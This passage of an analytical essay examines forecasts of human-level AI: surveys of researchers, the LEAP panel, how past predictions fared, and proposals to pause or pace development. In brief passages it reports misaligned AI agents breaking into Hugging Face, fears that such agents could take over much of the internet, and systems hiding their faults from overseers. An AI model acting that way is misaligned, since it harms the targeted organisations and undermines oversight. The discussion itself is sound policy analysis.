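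Engineers can supply some of this memory from outside. At maximum effort, the setup that preserved Astra's reasoning raised its ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 98.6%. The gain suggests that poor memory was holding the model back, and that engineers could fix much of the problem without a new kind of AI. But a single game is much shorter than a year in an accounting office, where a worker has to remember the right things and forget what is out of date.

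Demis Hassabis, who expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, also lists continual learning among the missing abilities. He and Karpathy disagree mainly about how long adding it will take, and neither the benchmarks nor the history of AI is a reliable guide to that. Karpathy has changed his mind about some of the evidence. Coding agents did not impress him in October 2025, but in February 2026 he wrote that they had basically started to work in December.

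Coding also shows why test results can mislead. In August 2025, METR looked at 18 programming tasks from real open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to use without more work. Some of it lacked documentation, and some had too few tests of its own. These figures are out of date, because the model's successors are much better at programming. But reviewers' time is still limited, so an AI that writes code ten times as fast will not produce ten times as much finished software if people still have to check, repair and maintain it.

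Test designers also need tasks that a computer can grade, so they tend to leave out messy ones, as Naam points out. The broad rankings also disagree. When OpenAI launched Astra, Epoch AI's index ranked it first, while another widely used index, from Artificial Analysis, gave it the same score as its predecessor, according to Pixel Magazine. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at software engineering. The software engineering gap was only three points, or about two months of progress at recent rates.

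Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved employees' leave without accounting for who would do the work, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. A fairly sensible person would avoid these mistakes, and no mathematics test would detect them. They are more informative than the loss, since plenty of people lose money on a new shop.

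This argument has held up better against the results of 2026 than the sceptics' other arguments, but it gives no date. Karpathy based his ten-year estimate on experience rather than a calculation, and steady doublings could close the gap sooner.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the debate about when human-level AI will arrive is partly misguided. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it, deciding to use them, and slowly reorganizing work around them. The later stages depend on people, laws and institutions, which don't change faster because a model scores higher on a benchmark. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades.

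Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electric power. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, once owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. A hospital may likewise need new procedures, new insurance and new rules about blame before it can let AI do more than draft notes. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption ought to be slow where mistakes can kill people.

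The early evidence on jobs is mixed. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to add staff. It also reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. Neither result looks like sudden replacement of workers, but the second suggests effects can appear in parts of the job market within a few years. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because a company can subscribe to it without rebuilding anything.

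Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AGI is a useful milestone, since they see no threshold at which a system's effects would suddenly change. The launch of GPT-6 Astra gives them some support. Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, but Huxiu reports that when one asked whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI, he said the term was now more of a mission or spiritual concept. Huxiu also reports that OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, Chollet by efficient learning, Google DeepMind by a profile of mental abilities, and Anthropic by how much a system speeds up research. A system could meet one of these definitions years before the others, and workplaces would not have to change when it did.

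Slow adoption across the economy is a good reason to expect gradual changes in employment, but a weak reason to expect that dangerous systems are far away. AI companies adopt their own models immediately, and a system can help design its successor without being used in hospitals. OpenAI's agents had never been on sale when they broke into Hugging Face.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that intelligence alone doesn't give a system power. The system also needs access to money, machines and computer networks, which people can limit with ordinary precautions such as audits and restricted permissions. Whether those precautions would hold against a system much more capable than its overseers is a question about control, not timing. In a joint article in November 2025, they agreed with Kokotajlo and his colleagues that AI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed strong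 AGI within the next decade, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that to happen.

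## Surveys, forecasting panels and how past forecasts turned out

Demis Hassabis expects human-level AI by 2029, while Andrej Karpathy thought in 2025 that it was about a decade away. Combining many people's answers makes a forecast depend less on any one person's view, but group forecasts range from the 2030s to the end of the century. Much of this range comes from how the organizers word the question, whom they ask and how they combine the answers.

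### The AI Impacts surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates below for the first three surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Those for the fourth come from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

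| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it expanded to six conferences and journals, emailed about 20,000 authors and offered each $50 to take part. About 15% of those it reached responded. In 2024 the response rate was 10%.

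With a response rate this low, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that few people could have joined because they were worried about AI, since the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". She also argues that few people quit because the questions annoyed them, since about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey.

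The remaining bias may make the dates too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI sooner. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably has too few people from frontier developers, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than people at frontier companies. One reason to include more company researchers in the sample is that they see unreleased models, but they also have more reason to believe that their own work is about to succeed.

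AI Impacts asks each person for three points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. It fits a smooth curve to those points to estimate the chance that person would give for any other year. It then averages everyone's curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The combined date can differ from the middle respondent's date. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 85%, 50% and 5%. The middle person's date is 2045, but the average chance is 47%, which is below 50%, so the combined date is later. A minority who think HLMI is centuries away can delay the combined date considerably. In the 2016 survey, people who had to name a year for full automation of labor gave a median answer of 100 years away, or about 2116, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The combined forecast was 2136, partly because it also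 included people who had answered a differently worded question.

The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in between. Over the same period, respondents' dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Although these shifts differ in size, both may have happened because respondents decided that everything would happen faster. HLMI went from 38 years away to 24, a cut of 37%. If a task was six years away in 2022, the same cut would make it 3.8 years away in 2023, so its date would move from 2028 to about 2027.

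### Why the same survey gave both 2047 and 2116

The HLMI and full-automation questions describe nearly the same event. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so the 69-year gap between the two groups' forecasts in 2023 can't be explained by differences in who was asked.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says the date for full automation is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. This is a mistake, because AI Impacts told respondents in both questions to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have thought about adoption despite this instruction, since "full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy.

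The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asked people when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, and to say when that would happen. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who has read the phrase "every task" and pictured typical ones. If this is the reason, the later date may reflect more careful thought, because a single job that machines can't do is enough to prevent full automation.

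Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain a little of the 69-year gap, but would explain all of it only if respondents thought a catastrophe was very likely. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap.

They also estimated the date by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then projecting that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation, which gives some support to the earlier date. But the projection assumes that the remaining distance is no harder than the distance already covered. People like Karpathy doubt this, pointing to the work needed for each further gain in reliability.

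Another change in wording made a large difference. AI Impacts asked half of the HLMI respondents for the year in which the chance of HLMI would reach a given level, and the other half for the chance by a given year. In 2023, answers to the first question gave a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years away, and answers to the second gave a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away. These are two ways of asking for the same curve, but the second produced later dates in each of the first three surveys. People may give low answers when asked about a date as close as ten years ahead, then keep their later answers consistent with them. AI Impacts combines both groups' answers, which is a reasonable compromise, but nobody knows whether the truth is in the middle.

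Wording also affects what people say about the danger. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a median chance of 5% that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A different group, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, gave 10%, although the outcome can't be more likely from one of these causes than from all of them together. AI Impacts describes a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after reading examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that this result has appeared only once and that the lower answers are not necessarily better. She accepts that researchers' answers are often inconsistent. The answers also vary so much that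 most must be fairly inaccurate, although the average could still be good.

### The LEAP panel and its date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly questions AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AGI meant a system on general sale that met two conditions:

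- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as a person costs to employ.

LEAP asked indirectly when such a system would exist. It asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that one existed, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

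The 2050 date assumes AGI arrives this century, and there is a 20% chance that it doesn't. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median would be in the late 2050s.

These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians does not give the median of people's combined answers. Here are three invented experts:

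| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Expert B | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Expert C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 19% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' overall chances is only 19%. The real difference could be small or large, and in either direction. Calculating it would require each panelist's pair of answers.

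The wording about agreement could also make the dates later. Some researchers already disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and a panel might take years to agree that a system meets every part of such a long definition. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 could therefore answer 2043.

LEAP's definition is demanding because it requires top-level professional work in every office job. In other ways it is easier to meet than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work, allows failure on some tasks and accepts a machine that costs more than a person. Most systems that reached HLMI would probably also count as AGI for LEAP, so one would expect LEAP's date to be earlier. It is eight years later than the 2042 from AI Impacts, even before counting the 20% chance that AGI never arrives this century. The definitions therefore can't explain this difference, but the people and the wording might. (The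 name HLMI doesn't settle the definition either. In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the term covers machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, which is a much lower bar.)

The panel's median date for AGI is late, but it also gives a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2039. That chance is high enough to worry about, because people might need a decade to prepare.

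LEAP also asked about METR's time horizons, and these answers are harder to defend. When the survey opened, the best published 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. Growing from 3.4 hours to eight takes one and a quarter doublings, or about nine months at that rate, but the experts seemed to allow three to four years. They may have expected a sharp slowdown, or doubted that METR would have tasks long enough to measure an eight-hour horizon. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037.

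On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. (Naam's chart of the same data shows about 4 hours.) The model had almost reached the experts' forecast for the end of the year.

### What other groups expect

Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, mostly give earlier dates than LEAP. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in early 2026 the central estimates were in the 2030s, both for these markets and for forecasts that extrapolate from computing power. Bettors have a reason to be accurate, but a weaker one when a bet may take ten years to pay out. The definitions also vary, and a market based on a narrow set of tests could correctly pay out long before HLMI is reached.

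In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. About 22% thought AGI already existed, and a further 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The survey was small and online, so the percentages are rough. But some of these researchers think AGI has arrived, while LEAP's median expert expects it in the middle of the century, so they almost certainly mean different things by the term.

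The public's forecasts are also contradictory. In LEAP, according to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions. It expected generative AI to assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while the experts expected 18%. Yet in a survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, the median American adult thought AGI was two years away and human-level AI five years away. People without a clear definition of "AGI" may take it to mean something like a better chatbot, while a question about working hours gives them something more concrete to think about.

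Experts and superforecasters can also disagree. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on the chance that AI progress would speed up enough to fit the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. Forecasters who specialize in AI gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, so part of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become.

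### Simon's twenty years, and other early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machines were still far from that in 1985. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. By then few researchers thought chess showed much about general intelligence, because the winning program could only play chess.

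In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and recent predictions were similar to earlier ones that had already failed. Breezy Scroll reports that Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University, apparently referring to this study, argued that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record". Torres said the study found that experts were no more accurate than the public. This slightly overstates the finding, because most of the predicted dates had not yet passed and nobody could tell who would be right.

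Respondents to the two latest AI Impacts surveys put HLMI 24 and 18 years ahead, in the same suspicious range. Researchers may favor answers of about twenty years because a date that close is interesting but too distant for them to be proved wrong soon. But respondents to the 2016 and 2022 surveys said 45 and 38 years, so researchers haven't simply repeated one number. Today's forecasters can also measure AI on many different tasks, whereas Simon had almost no trend to extrapolate from.

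The early failures are a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure of a date, but a weaker reason to expect human-level AI to be late. Every prediction of human-level AI that has come due so far was bound to be too early, because people would have stopped making forecasts if one had been right. Forecasts of "not before 2100" can't yet have been proved too late, because that would require human-level AI to have already arrived.

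### Forecasts made since 2025

More recent forecasts about specific tests, revenue and jobs are much easier to check. Todd compared several of them with what had happened by October 2026, including some he had made himself on the LEAP panel from August 2025.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
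| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
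| Effect on GDP and employment by now | Small (most forecasters) | Small |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests, so the typical forecasts were even further off. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders not at all. He suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have worked fairly well. That rule allows for up to three times as long as the leader predicted, so a two-year forecast would become two to six years.

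Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recalls that Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. That date has passed without such a system, at least on any demanding definition. At Davos in January 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, a forecast that has a year left to run.

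Todd gives two reasons why he was too cautious. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread how test scores grow. On a hard test, going from 2% to 4% is as big an improvement as going from 10% to 20%, because in both cases the odds of solving a problem roughly double. If a model scores 2% and its odds double every three months, it will score about 84% after two years. Someone who expected the score to keep rising by two points every three months, as it did at first, would predict 18%.

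This mistake is easy to correct, and Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected it. Superforecasters may be correcting it too. LEAP asked the same people in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters now also give slightly earlier dates than experts for AGI and for eight-hour tasks, so they are not always the more cautious group.

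### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described faster progress than has occurred, according to its own authors. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 they judged progress to be running at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace and moved their estimate of AGI's likely arrival to between 2029 and 2032. By the autumn they had raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%. At that rate, the 18 months after publication contained about 13 to 16 months of the scenario's events, so the world was two to five months behind.

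That is impressive for a detailed scenario that critics called science fiction. But the authors graded their own work and had to decide how much weight to give each of dozens of events. The period they have graded is also the less controversial part. Up to late 2026, the scenario mostly describes AI agents improving and companies spending more. For 2027, it describes AI taking over AI research and progress speeding up enormously. Someone who thinks this feedback loop will stall could have made roughly the same predictions for 2025 and 2026. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is more relevant to the 2027 predictions than the scenario's overall grade.

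### The forecast of 2054 for a major mathematical problem

In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers put a 50% chance on AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians have not yet validated the proof. Todd had put a 7% chance on AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, was one of the few people to predict it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

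If the proof holds, the researchers' median forecast of 2054 was 28 years too late, on a task close to their own expertise. One such error doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, because a median of 2054 allows for some chance of success by 2026. But the forecasts for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and revenue were all wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely to be bad luck alone. These errors are not independent, since underestimating how long the faster trend would last could have caused all of them. They are therefore much weaker evidence of poor forecasting than the same number of independent errors would be.

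The survey's mathematical forecast also fits badly with its forecast for HLMI. The researchers expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, but not to solve a problem of this kind until twelve years later. Both dates could be right, because human mathematicians might also have failed to solve the problem by 2042. But most respondents probably considered a Millennium problem one of the hardest things an AI could do, and it may turn out to have been easier than running a small shop. If so, researchers were wrong about which tasks are hard for AI as well as how fast it would improve. It is then hard to know whether their date for HLMI is too early or too late, because the tasks they thought were easy could take much longer than they expected.

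### From test scores to a date for human-level AI

One could use the recent misses to correct the long-range forecasts. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, about five years later. It reached 94% in about one year. If LEAP's experts overestimate the time to AGI by the same factor, dividing the 24 years from 2026 to their forecast of 2050 by five gives 2031. But the forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on the tests were right that it would have little effect on GDP and employment so far. If the AGI forecast is more like their economic forecasts, 2050 needs no correction.

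Neither comparison is very good. FrontierMath suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check the answers. GDP and employment depend on how quickly companies adopt AI, which the definition of HLMI leaves out. The share of work tasks done with AI falls between these two kinds of measure, and forecasters underestimated it, but by much less than they underestimated results on the tests.

Eighteen months of underestimated test scores are therefore strong evidence that forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, and weaker evidence that their dates for human-level AI are too late. But some experts expected AI to remain poor at advanced mathematics or unfamiliar games for many years, and those who based a late date on this now have less reason for it. It seems sensible to give early dates more weight than LEAP's experts did and put the chance of AGI by 2039 above 20%, though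 the record doesn't show how far above. Someone who thinks that reliability and learning on the job are the main obstacles could reasonably raise it only a little, because these tests barely measure either.

A date for HLMI may also be the wrong date to use when thinking about danger. One reader of an AI Impacts post about the 2023 survey objected in a comment that AI could kill everyone before anybody observed HLMI or full automation of labor. That seems right given the definitions, since an AI could be very dangerous while still unable to wire a house. The researchers did not treat a distant date as a reason to wait. In the survey that put HLMI in 2042, 72% of them wanted more work on AI safety, according to Portfolio, and their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similar loss of human power was 10%.

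## How the two questions affect each other

LeCun's two replies are connected. If human-level AI is decades away, developers have longer to learn how to make it safe and less reason to hurry, so they are more likely to hold back a dangerous system. If it is two years away, both advantages shrink. Restraint also affects the date, since human-level AI would arrive later than on the current trend if developers stopped training stronger models.

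### What a short timeline takes away

LeCun expects AI to become safe the way airliners did, through trial and correction, which takes time. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its developers can learn from the failure, and people may not want to be test subjects. If this limit applied to all AI, capabilities could not advance far beyond what developers had learned from real use. But AI companies can use their own models for research without waiting for customers.

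Laws also take time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. New York's AI safety law will take effect about 18 months after legislators passed the first version. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in that time. A law written for models that can do an hour's work would then apply to models that can do about three days' work.

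Safety research needs time too, but some years are more useful for it than others. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could have learned little from them about those problems. If he is right, a long timeline is less reassuring, because twenty years of slow progress followed by one year of very fast progress might leave little more time for useful research than a short timeline would.

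A short timeline also makes being first more valuable. A two-month lead today could decide a race that ends in 18 months, but it is probably worth little in a race that lasts 20 years, because the lead will change hands many times. In the race models, a larger prize for winning pushes companies to move faster.

A short timeline makes restraint easier in one way. Only a few companies could build human-level AI within two years, and five companies can reach agreement more easily than 50. Over 20 years, many more developers will probably acquire the chips and knowledge to build it, and one developer's mistake can be enough to cause a disaster.

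### Whether a visible danger makes people more careful

People may also be more willing to hold back when they can see the danger. In 2024, American officials went to Switzerland to discuss AI risks with a Chinese delegation. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and quickly turned to export controls. In May 2026, alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to explore reviving the talks.

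The American government also became more willing to intervene. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls. It also says OpenAI was "forced" to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, which suggests more pressure than the request described in other accounts.

Company leaders also changed their positions. Days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei said he wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a more capable group of agents as misaligned as those involved in the break-in could have done catastrophic damage. In September 2026, he feared that within six to 12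 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet.

These events are only partial evidence that a near danger produces restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training for only weeks, and Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause just a few months earlier. President Trump called the worry that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", as CBS News reported in September.

The leaders also reacted to visible accidents that did little damage, and a system that hides its faults might not cause any. If Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months was right, the alarm came too late for a law that takes as long as New York's. Restraint would be most likely if an alarming but harmless accident happened many years before AI could cause a catastrophe.

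### How much a one-year halt would delay human-level AI

Forecasters often assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues assume this when they expect AI to be able to replace an AI company's researchers in 2027, and so does anyone who simply extends the trend in time horizons. The assumption could make their forecasts wrong, by an amount that depends on who stops.

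Suppose human-level AI would otherwise arrive in January 2030, and a one-year halt begins in January 2028. Suppose also that the leading company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival, and that the best open-weight models and developers outside the United States are both about four months behind the best closed models.

| Who halts for a year | Delay | New arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| One developer that isn't in the lead | None | January 2030 |
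| The leading developer | 2 months | March 2030 |
| All American developers, if foreign ones can keep up their pace alone | 4 months | May 2030 |
| All American developers, if foreign ones can only catch up with existing models | 12 months | January 2031 |
| All developers | Up to 12 months | By January 2031 |

A leader that stops alone for a year delays human-level AI by only two months and ends up ten months behind its rival. This is why, as Axios observed, no single lab can risk stopping alone.

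The two rows for an American halt differ because a four-month lag measures only how quickly followers match a model that already exists. They may be learning from the leader's published methods or training their models on its models' answers (distillation). Neither method would help them once they took the lead. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei does, and especially doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself if America halted. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Anthropic's scenario for 2028, Chinese companies overtake American ones because of weak controls on chips, not a pause.

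Even a one-year worldwide halt might delay human-level AI by less than a year. Chipmakers could keep making chips during the halt, and developers could use them all when training resumed. If half of normal progress comes from extra computing power, developers might recover six months almost at once, leaving a delay of six months. A halt that scared away investors would cause a delay longer than the halt itself.

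The possibility of a halt need not change a forecast much. A 25% chance of a worldwide one-year halt should delay a forecaster's average date for human-level AI by at most three months. A longer halt or a permanent limit would have a much larger effect.

Forecasts can also change the decisions they depend on. If a forecast of human-level AI in 2028 frightens governments into a two-year halt, it may arrive in 2030, and the forecast will look wrong even though it was correct about what would have happened without the halt. The same forecast could instead increase the danger by convincing companies that they need to hurry.

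### Four proposals to slow down together

According to Anthropic, quoted in Lawfare, a meaningful pause would require well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. None of the main proposals of 2026 meets all these requirements.

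| Proposal | What it would bind | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July | Nobody yet | Its signers want help developing the tools |
| Amodei's plan, September | First, each company to admit evaluators; later, the pace of AI in democracies and then worldwide | Evaluators working inside companies |
| Pachocki's limits, November | Developers not to pass an agreed level of capability until monitoring improves | A shared measure of capability, with no verifier named |
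| US–China dialogue, from September | The two governments to communicate about AI incidents | Each side would need its own reporting rules |

The letter's signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI. They wanted "the option to buy time", as the letter puts it (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed at its launch on 28 July. Willison later gave the number as 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

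thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. That probably helped it win so many signatures, because people could sign while disagreeing about whether to slow down now. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules instead of waiting for an international agreement. The government hasn't embraced the international part. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

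Amodei's plan starts with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who have much the same access as employees and can check whether a company follows its own safety practices. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and OpenAI followed. But thezvi says the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Also, nobody has set a limit on how fast companies can develop AI, so evaluators have no such limit to enforce.

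The second step is to set a limit, and companies may break the law if they do it themselves. An agreement among competitors to hold back products can look like a cartel, even if its purpose is safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial joint safety testing. A law that set the limit would avoid much of this problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

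Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the first essay, but both governments whose cooperation it needs rejected it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins", while Beijing called the plan a "Cold War playbook". China's suspicion is understandable, because Amodei is asking it to cooperate with a plan intended partly to keep it behind. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake America.

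Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. The first reason does not apply to a pause that China joins and others can verify. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody. If he would not, his disagreement with people who want a pause is about the benefits and dangers of AI, and better verification won't resolve it.

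Pachocki's proposal is the most specific about what to limit. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next token in a text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … to the N tokens that actually come next,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began to solve open mathematical problems about 0.76. Lower scores mean better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.7, where that probability would be about 50%.

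Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to pass a chosen score until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He did not set the first limit or a date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that he also didn't say who would verify the milestone.

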